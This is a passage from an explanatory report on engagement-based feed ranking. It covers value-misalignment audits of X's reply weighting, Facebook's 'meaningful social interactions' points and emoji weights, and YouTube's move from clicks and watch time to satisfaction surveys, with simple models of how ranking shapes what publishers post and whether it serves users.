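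X favoured posts about obeying rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It demoted posts about caring, being dependable, concern for humanity and protecting nature. Schwartz's scheme classes the favoured values as conservation, which had a coefficient of 0.133. The coefficients were 0.034 for openness to change, −0.036 for self-enhancement and −0.054 for self-transcendence, which includes caring and protecting nature.

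The team then compared each user's ranking of the 19 values with the order in which X amplified them, using a rank correlation. This is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They made the same comparison for the accounts users followed and the posts they liked, reposted and replied to. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The amplified posts did not match users' values, with an overall correlation of −0.150.

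| Users' values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, in a replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values users thought X amplified | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

These correlations are weak. If X ignored users' values, it would favour the one a user cares about more in half of all randomly chosen pairs of values. By a standard approximation, −0.229 corresponds to about 42 per cent of pairs and −0.041 to about 49 per cent, while the 0.302 for followed accounts corresponds to about 60 per cent. The ranking was therefore close to neutral for Republicans. In the preregistered replication, their correlation was slightly positive, and the gap between the parties appeared again.

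Epstein and colleagues appear to compare every user with a single list of amplification coefficients, estimated across all users. If so, a ranking that favoured conservative themes for everybody would produce the same gap, because Democrats and Republicans hold different values. The figure of −0.229 therefore doesn't show that X learned to send each Democrat posts that he or she would dislike.

Another audit gives some support to both explanations. *Value misalignment* covers only followed accounts, whereas *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares users' exposure to different kinds of content in the For You and Following feeds. For You amplified right-leaning content by 22.3 per cent for left-leaning users and 24.5 per cent for right-leaning ones, which looks like a slant that applies to everyone. But it amplified toxic content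 by 80.3 per cent for left-leaning users and had no significant effect on it for right-leaning ones, a difference that a uniform preference for toxic posts wouldn't produce.

### How an argument could steer the feed

Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain the misalignment. A user who cares about wild places might see a post in favour of drilling in a nature reserve and write an angry reply. The log records her reply, and the next round of training raises the predicted probability that she will reply to similar posts. Replies carry a large weight in the ranking formula, so those posts now score higher and she sees more of them. She argues with some of those too, and the system treats each reply as further evidence that she is interested.

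The team measured much of what this account depends on. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, so X would have to give them disproportionate weight for the account to hold. Epstein and colleagues cite Twitter's 2023 code, in which a reply weighs up to 27 times as much as a like (Messing's figures for that release imply 54).

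A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose that predicted probabilities match how often people really act, and that every engagement other than a reply is a like. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, the 6.8 replies in every 100 engagements contribute about 184 points and the 93.2 likes contribute about 93, so replies supply about two thirds of the total. At the ratio of 10 in the August 2026 code, replies would still supply about 42 per cent of the total, despite being only 6.8 per cent of engagements.

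The claim that replying to such posts leads the feed to show more of them is an inference. The researchers recorded engagement during the 24 hours after they saved the feeds, so the replies they observed can't have shaped those feeds. The inference relies on the assumption that users had already been replying in the same way. It's also possible that people argue with more disagreeable posts because the feed shows them more.

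There is also little evidence about replies. The 1,023 participants viewed 31,536 posts during those 24 hours, but only 149 of them engaged with any posts that had value labels, for a total of 961 engagements. If 6.8 per cent of those were replies, the correlations for replies are based on about 65 replies, split between two parties. The correlation of −0.070 for Democrats is the only negative one among the types of engagement, and a few dozen replies could easily move it above zero.

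Popularity could explain the party gap more simply. Across X, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Other users' engagement is one of the best predictors of what a given user will do, so a ranking could pass that slant on even to a Democrat who never replies to posts. Epstein and colleagues report this pattern alongside the reply loop, and both could easily contribute to the gap.

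The paper calls for causal tests with more data. Some coverage for the general public was less careful. Stuff reprinted an article in which Epstein, Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and Michael Bernstein call the weight on replies "the smoking gun". Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper found the opposite for likes and reposts, which make up most engagement. Epstein was more cautious in an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He called the study observational and said the difference between the parties might come from the supply of right-wing posts or from how readily Democrats argue, but that he didn't want to speculate.

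The data also predate X's rebuilt ranking system of January 2026. The new model still learns from replies, so the loop could exist there too, but neither audit tested it.

### X's answer

The best evidence for the loop so far comes from Nikita Bier, who had recently been X's head of product. After the study appeared in August, he responded that the model's predictions of replies had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into responding. According to 404 Media, he wrote that X knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". Epstein and colleagues could only infer this causal step. Bier was in a position to know, but he gave no data.

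Bier added that X had dealt with the problem in July by giving the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This seems to be the change he announced on 13 July, which *X Updates Algorithm to Prioritise Mutual Followers in Reply Threads* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026) reported. He said then that friends had been appearing too rarely in replies, so the reply section felt like a "battleground" full of people users didn't recognise.

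Post A, the puppy picture from the previous section, scored 0.15, with 0.10 from a likely like and 0.05 from a possible reply. If a friend posted it, the boost in the August code would add 15 to the reply weight, raising the reply part to 0.20 and the whole score to 0.30. Multiplying the weight by 15 instead would raise the reply part to 0.75 and the score to 0.85. Foreground Digital reads the code the same way as JOPR in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

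Even the smaller boost changes the order. Post B, the provocative remark about keeping dogs in flats, scores 0.23 if it comes from a stranger and the user has no chance of rejecting it. It used to rank above the friend's puppy post, which scored 0.15, but now ranks below it because the boost raises the puppy post to 0.30. If post B also comes from a friend, it still scores much higher than the puppy post. The boost therefore moves provocative strangers down the ranking, but it also gives provocative friends more reach.

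A tenfold reduction is a large claim for a change of this kind. The boost can't directly help users with no active friends on X, because it has no posts to push above the ragebait in their feeds. If those users accounted for a quarter of all the ragebait shown before July, the total couldn't have fallen by more than a factor of four, even if everyone else stopped seeing any. For a tenfold drop, their share must have been under a tenth. That may be true, or Bier may have counted only some kinds of ragebait, or only strangers' posts.

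X could settle this with an A/B test that turned the boost off for a random group of users. Someone would have to define ragebait before the test began. The definition couldn't rely on reply counts, because the boost is meant to increase replies to friends. People who didn't know which feed a post came from could label the posts. The results would need to separate friends' posts from strangers', and users with many friends on X from users with few. Asking users Milli's question, whether they want to be shown posts like this one, would show whether they liked what replaced the ragebait.

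The reply loop needs a different test. JOPR found a setting in X's code, currently zero, that can hide a random share of posts from particular viewers for experiments. X could use it to hide some provocative posts from people likely to argue with them, then check whether those people saw fewer such posts in the following weeks than people who had the chance to reply. Researchers without access to X's systems could approximate this by asking a random half of their volunteers to stop replying to posts they dislike, and saving everyone's feeds before and after.

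## Facebook: points for comments and reactions, and how publishers adapted

Facebook faced the problem of angry replies years before X did. In January 2018 it changed its main feed, the News Feed, to favour posts that people would comment on. Within a year publishers were complaining that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts, and some of Facebook's own data scientists agreed. We know this in detail because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress a large collection of internal documents in 2021.

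### Thirty points for a comment

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal Facebook documents, reports that staff feared users might eventually leave. Staff never established the cause, but suspected that video and other professional material contributed.

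In public, Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason. He said research had found that interacting with people was better for users' well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), the head of News Feed warned publishers that pages whose posts drew few comments or reactions could lose the most reach, and said Facebook would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting. The public and private motives were compatible because, as one employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

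Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz reported for CNN, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, that staff devised its points in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post, so the points partly measured what would keep people posting.

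| Action | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for invitations, with 5 points for a reply and 30 for a significant reply. A comment was significant if it had at least five tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 9 points (30 × 0.3), compared with 1 point for a friend's like, if that counted in full.

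Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the survey work looked limited, because the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Comments of the same length earned the same points whether they offered condolences or abuse. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that MSI was no "sea change" because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She said the company had tested three strengths of the scale on some users before launch.

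The change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts shared by close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But in data scientists' repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. The effect on use also varied by country. In India the change reduced daily use on Android phones, and by the end of September Facebook had chosen 11 countries for a mix of MSI and more video.

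### Parties that turned negative

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to a Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. If all the comments were long enough for Facebook to count them as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes from the same people. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed, and Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

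Peretti had a motive to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked his claim that November and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites, and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is only a correlation, and a shocking story may attract both clicks and angry comments, but the cause hardly matters to a publisher deciding what to write next.

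Political parties described a similar change. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to make 80 per cent of its posts negative, up from half. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

These are the parties' own accounts, and it is convenient for them to blame an algorithm for their own conduct. Politics was also changing for other reasons. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise followed the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could have caused much of it. Still, parties in several countries independently gave the same explanation. Facebook could have tested it by comparing parties in the 11 countries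 that got more video with parties elsewhere.

An ordinary A/B test would have missed the effect. A party writes one post for all its followers, so it has little reason to change its tone while only a few of them have the new ranking. Both groups in the test therefore read posts written for the old ranking, and after the launch even a control group read posts written for the new one.

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, was particularly worried about a part of the ranking called "downstream MSI". It raised a post if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Such posts reach people who have no connection to the author, and the company's researchers found misinformation and violent content unusually common among reshares. Facebook removed this boost for political and health posts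 in spring 2020, after early tests showed that reducing it cut the spread of false content. When the team proposed going further, Zuckerberg agreed to testing but, according to the team leader's memo, made any launch depend on the effect on MSI points: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs accused the Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders and staff. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media. That is true, but the claim in the internal memos was narrower: that the change rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to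 addressing this claim when he said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the integrity team existed to find and limit such exploitation.

In *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity employee told Newton that most of the leaked documents are posts and comment threads from Facebook's internal network, so a strongly worded memo may express one employee's opinion rather than a company finding.

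### Cutting the points for anger

In 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes, reasoning that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so probably signals a stronger response. Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced what happened next in a Washington Post article, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. The weight applied to all five new emoji, including "love". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* raised this objection to the Post's headline, which could suggest that Facebook singled out anger.

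People often press "angry" because they dislike a post, and Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to do so, but Facebook's ranking system counted the click in favour of showing more posts like it. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

In 2018 Facebook cut the value of every emoji reaction to four likes. In 2019 staff proposed separate values for different emoji, but the plan to apply them worldwide was dropped at the last minute because, as one employee later wrote, "the voice of caution won out". In 2020, after further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut the value of every reaction to 1.5 likes. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Metz found that the team had asked the communications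 department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

When Facebook cut the value of an "angry" reaction to zero points, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site didn't fall. The steady activity is less surprising given that a 2020 document counted 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. Even at the old rate of five points, "angry" would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from those three buttons. Those points still mattered a great deal to the few posts that attracted them.

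The weights also interfered with Facebook's other safeguards. The company demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few were as high as a billion. A post with a score that high would stay at the top of the feed even after the score was halved.

### Posts that were "bad for the world"

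Cutting the points for "angry" reactions to zero had no measurable downside for Facebook, but another attempt in 2020 did. Staff asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that had reached many people. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts in the feed. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported the results in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

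The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but users also opened Facebook less often. The company calls these visits "sessions", and executives watch the number closely. In an internal summary, the team called the results good apart from the drop in sessions, which it gave as its reason for trying something else. Its next version demoted more posts, but less strongly. That version left more objectionable material in the feed but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

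Facebook therefore used users' answers to choose which posts to demote, and the number of sessions to choose how far to demote them. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never makes a change to News Feed solely because of its effect on time spent. Users' answers and session counts measure different things, since a user may enjoy a post that he or she thinks is bad for everyone else. A fall in sessions could mean that people missed something they liked, or that fewer arguments were drawing them back to check on replies. The session count doesn't distinguish between these causes, so both count as a loss.

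The survey wasn't a neutral measure of users' wishes either. Cunningham says platforms often try several wordings and keep the one whose answers best match their internal measures of sensitive content, which is how they arrive at odd questions such as whether a post is good for the world. He thinks they do this to reduce such content without appearing to judge it. He adds that in 2020 managers told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak only of user preferences.

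### Why the most clickable headlines are often false

Publishers can learn what a ranking rewards without knowing its weights. They can watch their own figures, as BuzzFeed did, or copy what has already worked. Cunningham cites internal analyses from 2019 that found troll farms ran a substantial share of Facebook's top pages and groups. Their main tactic was to repost other people's material that had already drawn high engagement.

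He also gives a small model of how competition for clicks affects truth. Each reader sees one headline with appeal *s* and decides whether to click. A true story is worth *s* to the reader and a false one is worth nothing. Honest publishers can only run the true stories they have, while dishonest ones can invent a headline with any appeal.

Readers can't tell true headlines from false ones, but they know how common false ones are at each level of appeal, and are likelier to click when they expect more from the story. If headlines at one level were getting extra clicks, dishonest publishers would flock to that level until readers grew suspicious and the advantage disappeared. Above some threshold *k*, every headline must therefore offer the same expected value. Writing *H*(*s*) and *D*(*s*) for the amounts of honest and dishonest headlines at appeal *s*, we have

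$$s\cdot\frac{H(s)}{H(s)+D(s)}=k$$

The fraction is the true share, so it equals *k*/*s*, and

$$\text{false share}=1-\frac{k}{s}$$

No headline below the threshold *k* is false, because inventing a dull story isn't worth the trouble. A fifth of headlines are false at 1.25 times *k*, half at twice *k* and three quarters at four times *k*.

The threshold, *k*, depends on how much the dishonest publishers produce. If honest headlines are spread evenly in appeal from 0 to 1, and there is one dishonest headline for every four honest ones, *k* is 0.5. A fifth of all headlines are then false, but a third of those above the threshold are, and half of those at the top. If the dishonest publishers double their output, *k* falls to 0.38 and about 62 per cent of the most appealing headlines are false.

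Readers in this model aren't fooled on average, but false headlines still leave them worse off. In the first example, every headline above the threshold has an expected value of 0.5, whereas the true ones alone would average 0.75. Honest publishers are worse off too, because a wonderful true story gets no more clicks than a fairly good one. Click rates are equal everywhere above *k*, so a recommender needs some other information about quality to identify which of these headlines are true.

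Knowing who the publisher is would help. Cunningham argues that newspapers avoid printing whatever headline would sell best today because doing so would reduce their later sales, but this restraint weakens when a reader meets an unfamiliar source in a feed. The model's assumption that false stories are worthless to readers may also be too optimistic, since people who enjoy a falsehood about the other party have less reason to suspect it.

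### How to choose weights

A platform can respond by changing which actions count. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) work out how it should do so. Their model has one user and two producers, one of whom has made the better post. The platform ranks the two posts by the usual weighted sum.

Three properties of an action matter. It is faithful to value if the user is much more likely to take it on the better post. It is noisy if the model has trouble predicting it, perhaps because it is rare. It is robust if producers find it expensive to manipulate. When the prediction errors are independent, the best weights for the user are

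$$w_j\propto\frac{\text{faithfulness}_j}{\text{variance}_j}$$

Suppose a "love" has a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3, while a like has a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.1. Faithfulness is how much higher the reaction's predicted score is, on average, for the better post. The formula gives a love a weight of 2 and a like a weight of 4, so a like should count twice as much, although a love indicates more about what the user values. The table shows how often the better post would rank first.

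| Weight on love : weight on like | Better post ranks first |
| --- | --- |
| 5 : 1 (Facebook's ratio in 2017) | 81% |
| 0 : 1 (likes alone) | 81% |
| 3 : 2 (in proportion to faithfulness) | 85% |
| 1 : 2 (the formula) | 88% |

With these invented numbers, Facebook's ratio does no better than ignoring loves entirely, because it multiplies their noise along with their information.

The most surprising result is that the formula doesn't include robustness, meaning how hard an action is to manipulate. Both producers put effort into manipulating the actions that carry heavy weights and are easy to manipulate. Since manipulation is equally hard for both, they make the same effort, which leaves the order of the user's posts unchanged and wastes the producers' work. A platform that cares about producers should therefore favour actions that are hard to manipulate, but one that cares only about the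 user doesn't need to.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that manipulation leaves the value of the post unchanged. Milli and colleagues point out that this assumption would fail if the effort improved posts. It would also fail if the effort made them worse, as it did when the Polish party wrote more attacks. If every party does the same, their order in the feed may not change, but everyone reads nastier posts. Some publishers may also find manipulation harder than others do, and one with scruples about outrage will lose ground to one without any.

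The team tested the formula on Facebook links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a month, drawn from a dataset of about 70 million shared links. They calculated weights from one month's reactions and used them to rank the next month's links. They had no direct measure of value, so they assumed that "love" reactions indicated it and valued every other reaction by its correlation with "love". The formula's ranking delivered more of this value than rankings based on Facebook's five-to-one weights or on faithfulness alone. It also contained less misinformation and more links to reputable sites.

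The gain in value is partly circular, since the researchers defined value by a reaction they also used to rank posts. The gain in accuracy is better evidence because they had not aimed for it. It is also a little odd, because their formula put the most weight on "love" and "wow", and Facebook's staff had found "wow" to be more common on toxic posts and misinformation. No one used the resulting feed, so there is no evidence from the test of how publishers would have responded.

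### A different supply of posts

Clementson (2026) argued in November, in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, that publishers' response to ranking deserves as much study as its effect on readers. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" because it rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the mix of posts available to everyone gradually changes. He thinks this explains how ranking could do serious damage even though some experiments that changed people's feeds for a few months found no measurable effect on several political attitudes. As in the audit of Twitter, even a chronological feed contains posts written to do well in the ranked one.

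Clementson's article is a commentary, and the mechanism he describes is easier to illustrate than to measure. The Facebook documents suggest that it affects ordinary users as well as publishers. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?". The employee who wrote it called the evidence in favour of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", but argued that good ranking leaves almost no downside to befriending people one doesn't care about, because their dull posts rarely appear. Friend lists then fill up with acquaintances, the employee argued, and people share fewer personal things with them. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the employee was right, ranking had contributed to the decline in personal posts that the 2018 change was meant to reverse.

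Facebook eventually demoted news as a whole. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) studied more than five million posts by 40 news organisations, along with posts from 21 pages that don't carry news, and concluded that changes to the ranking had made news less visible. Demoting a whole subject reduces the reward for careful reporting as well as for inflammatory headlines.

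## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

Whereas Facebook spent years adjusting the points it gave for comments and reactions, YouTube changed what it counted. It first recommended videos people were likely to click on, then, from 2012, videos likely to keep them watching. Later it added predictions of how people would rate a video if asked.

### Clicks and minutes

A click shows only that a video's title and thumbnail attracted a viewer. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube's Cristos Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a promising video and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks on another and finds the same thing. A system that counts clicks scores this search higher than one in which the first click leads to the highlights.

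In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube admitted that its suggestions had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, adding "Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?" Uploaders took advantage, including the "Reply Girls", the subject of a WNYC Studios programme in which Goodrow explained the alternative. He said a camera salesperson can tell you which model most people buy, but it would be more useful to know how much they liked it afterwards. YouTube would use watch time as its evidence of how much people liked a video.

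The new system favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched next. YouTube warned uploaders that shortening videos to get more people to finish them wouldn't help, and that padding them could backfire.

Views fell by 20 per cent at once, according to Goodrow. YouTube's 2012 post says that total viewing rose immediately and kept rising, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had fallen. Softpedia's figures show the average view lengthening by 17 per cent, from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, which would leave total viewing about 7 per cent down if views fell by 20 per cent. Compared with March 2011, when the average was 2.96 minutes and views were at about the same level, total viewing was up by a third. The two accounts may use different starting points.

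Neither account covers whether people came back more often. "Retention" in YouTube's post means how much of a video people watch. YouTube later told Business Insider that watch time had grown by 50 per cent a year since the change. That growth combines the effects of new viewers, more frequent visits and longer visits, and watch time would probably have grown a good deal anyway as more people bought smartphones.

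### Asking people whether it was worth watching

Watch time has its own weakness. Goodrow says he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language on YouTube. He and his colleague Jim McFadden told reporters, in a story carried by Arab News, that they wanted to prevent the bad feelings that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. YouTube therefore began using a large, continuous survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommendation system had changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which YouTube judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

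In the survey, people rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube calls time spent on videos they rate four or five stars "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so a model is trained on their responses to predict how everyone else would have answered. Engineers keep some answers out of the training data and use them to check the predictions.

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe how Google put such predictions into the ranking of YouTube's suggestions. One neural network makes several predictions about each of a few hundred candidate videos. Some concern engagement, such as whether the user will click and how long he or she will watch. Others concern satisfaction, such as whether the user will like the video or dismiss it, and what rating it will get. The software combines the predictions by "weighted multiplication", which presumably means

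$$\text{score}=\prod_k \hat y_k^{\,w_k}$$

where each *ŷ* is a prediction and each *w* its weight. X adds its predictions together, so a high chance of a reply can make up for a low chance of a like. In a product, a prediction close to zero drags down the whole score.

The weights still decide close cases. Suppose the model predicts that a user will watch video A for six minutes, with a 50 per cent chance of a good rating, and video B for four minutes, with an 80 per cent chance. If both weights are 1, B scores higher, by 3.2 to 3.0. If the weight on satisfaction is 0.5, A scores higher, by 4.2 to 3.6. Zhao and colleagues write that Google's engineers tuned the weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction, but they don't say how much extra watch time makes up for a rating one star lower.

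Their experiments on YouTube show that better predictions can improve both goals, whereas changing the weights would improve one and worsen the other. The old network made all its predictions from the same shared layers. The new one contained eight smaller networks, called experts, and each prediction could use them in different proportions. In live tests, time spent watching recommended videos rose by 0.45 per cent and the survey measure of satisfaction by 3.07 per cent. Part of the improvement came from the new network's size, since enlarging the old one to match gave gains of 0.1 and 1.89 per cent.

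Zhao and colleagues corrected for people's habit of clicking on whatever is at the top of the list. They added a small side network that learned how much of the response came from a video's position, and they left position out when ranking new videos. This raised engagement by a further 0.24 per cent.

YouTube overrides viewers' satisfaction on some subjects. Goodrow points out that a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Human evaluators therefore judge samples of news and information for accuracy and expertise, and YouTube uses a model to extend their judgements to the rest of the site. Goodrow adds that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. If that result is typical, promoting some videos that attract clicks doesn't increase watch time.

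YouTube's current descriptions of its aim emphasise satisfaction more than watch time. In February 2026 its help page for creators listed two goals for the algorithm, which were to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". By June, YouTube's *Recommendations* page referred to "relevant and satisfying viewing experiences" and listed satisfaction surveys among the sources of information. Todd Beaupré of YouTube said, in remarks quoted by Search Engine Journal, that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Watch time is still a factor, however. Fortune reported in 2019 that YouTube had adopted total time on site as a metric alongside "quality watch time", and that the two metrics influenced much more than recommendations.

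### From a few answers to everyone

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5 per cent of views, and that people click on fewer than 2 per cent of those questionnaires. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer about once every three months, so the model predicts that person's satisfaction ratings almost entirely from behaviour and other people's answers.

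Surveys contain information that behaviour lacks. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than two million survey answers from a large, unnamed platform. People who gave higher ratings had usually got further through the item, but ratings varied widely among people who had got equally far.

The people who answer are not typical, though. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, another Google paper, by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, found that about 2 per cent of users answered and that satisfied users answered more often. Suppose a platform sends 10,000 surveys about videos that satisfied 60 per cent of their viewers. If 3 per cent of the satisfied viewers and 1 per cent of the others answer, the platform gets 180 good ratings and 40 bad ones, so satisfaction appears to be 82 per cent.

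The paper's remedy is to estimate how likely each person was to answer and weight each answer by the inverse of that probability. In the example, each good rating would count 33 times and each bad one 100 times, which restores the true 60 per cent. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall, most of all among people who seldom answer surveys, but rose slightly among those who answer most.

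This works only if the model can distinguish satisfied from dissatisfied viewers before they answer. It has no ratings from people who didn't respond, so it estimates the probability of an answer from the user, the item and the situation. If the two groups look the same on those measures, every answer gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 82 per cent. The researchers also capped the weights to keep a few rare answers from dominating the estimate, so some reluctant respondents still count for too little.

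Accuracy on held-back answers can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, a model given the user's history and situation, but not the item, predicted ratings as well as one given the item, its creator and the time spent on it. Some people may be generous raters. Recognising them makes predictions more accurate but doesn't help to choose between two videos for the same person.

Because of the regressional Goodhart effect, ranking then selects for videos whose predicted ratings are too high. The 2025 system gave a recommendation no reward if its predicted chance of satisfying the user was below 75 per cent. Above that, it multiplied the engagement reward by the prediction. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidate videos have a true 70 per cent chance of satisfying someone and the other 100 have an 80 per cent chance. Suppose also that the model's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of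 five percentage points. About 143 of the weaker videos and 84 of the better ones would then clear the threshold. Their average predicted chance would be 79 per cent, but their average true chance would be 74 per cent. Nearly two thirds of them would have a true chance below the threshold.

Engineers can correct for this if they know how large the errors are, and held-back survey answers help them estimate that. But those answers concern videos that an earlier ranking chose, and a new ranking may favour videos on which the model makes different errors. A more direct check would be to survey people about the videos the new ranking puts on top and compare their answers with the predictions.

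Christakopoulou and colleagues' 2025 study includes some real survey answers. In an A/B test lasting more than a month, five-star ratings rose by 0.48 per cent and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89 per cent. Likes also rose and dislikes fell, although neither was a target. These results are more persuasive than the paper's headline measure, a 0.23 per cent rise in "satisfied engagement", which comes from a second model's predictions. That model had a different design and inputs, but if it also learned from the sort of people who are willing to answer surveys, it could make the same mistakes as the first.

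The timing of the question also matters. Kuaishou asks people whether they are satisfied as soon as they have watched seven seconds or half of a video, while it is still playing. The Google surveys ask about items from the user's recent history. Li and colleagues chose an immediate question to measure the experience of the current video, but someone who watches forty videos may honestly say yes to each one and still regret spending the evening that way.

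### Two selves and a stopping rule

In 2012 YouTube wrote that if people watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Kleinberg and colleagues built their model, described earlier, to show when more watching doesn't mean that people are happier.

In that model, *p* is the chance that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next item, and *q* is the chance that the reflective self still wants more. Items the reflective self wants are worth *v* each on average, and any beyond those are worth nothing. Every item takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere.

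The reflective self never chooses to leave before it has had enough. Until then its prospects after each item are the same as they were at the start, so a visit worth beginning is also worth continuing. It knows about the impulsive self and takes the likely surplus viewing into account when deciding whether to open the app at all. The expected net benefit *S* and session length *T* of a visit are

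$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If *S* would be negative, the person stays away and both are zero.

Suppose a change to the feed makes sessions longer and leaves *v* alone. Each extra item that the reflective self wanted adds *v* − *W*, and each surplus item costs *W*. The person therefore ends up worse off if

$$\frac{\text{extra surplus items}}{\text{all extra items}}>1-\frac{W}{v}$$

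If an item is worth 1.5 times the alternative use of the time, the change does harm once more than a third of the added viewing is surplus. If it is worth only 1.1 times as much, the threshold is 9 per cent.

Longer sessions can also do harm when *v* falls. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions isn't the best one for the user, it has either a higher *p* than the best feed, or a higher *q* and a lower *v*. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Even people with no impulsive self would want to keep watching, because they still haven't learned what they came for.

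They also prove that the feed with the longest sessions is close to the best one for the user if no available content has a high *p* and all of it has about the same *v*.

### Junk food and salad

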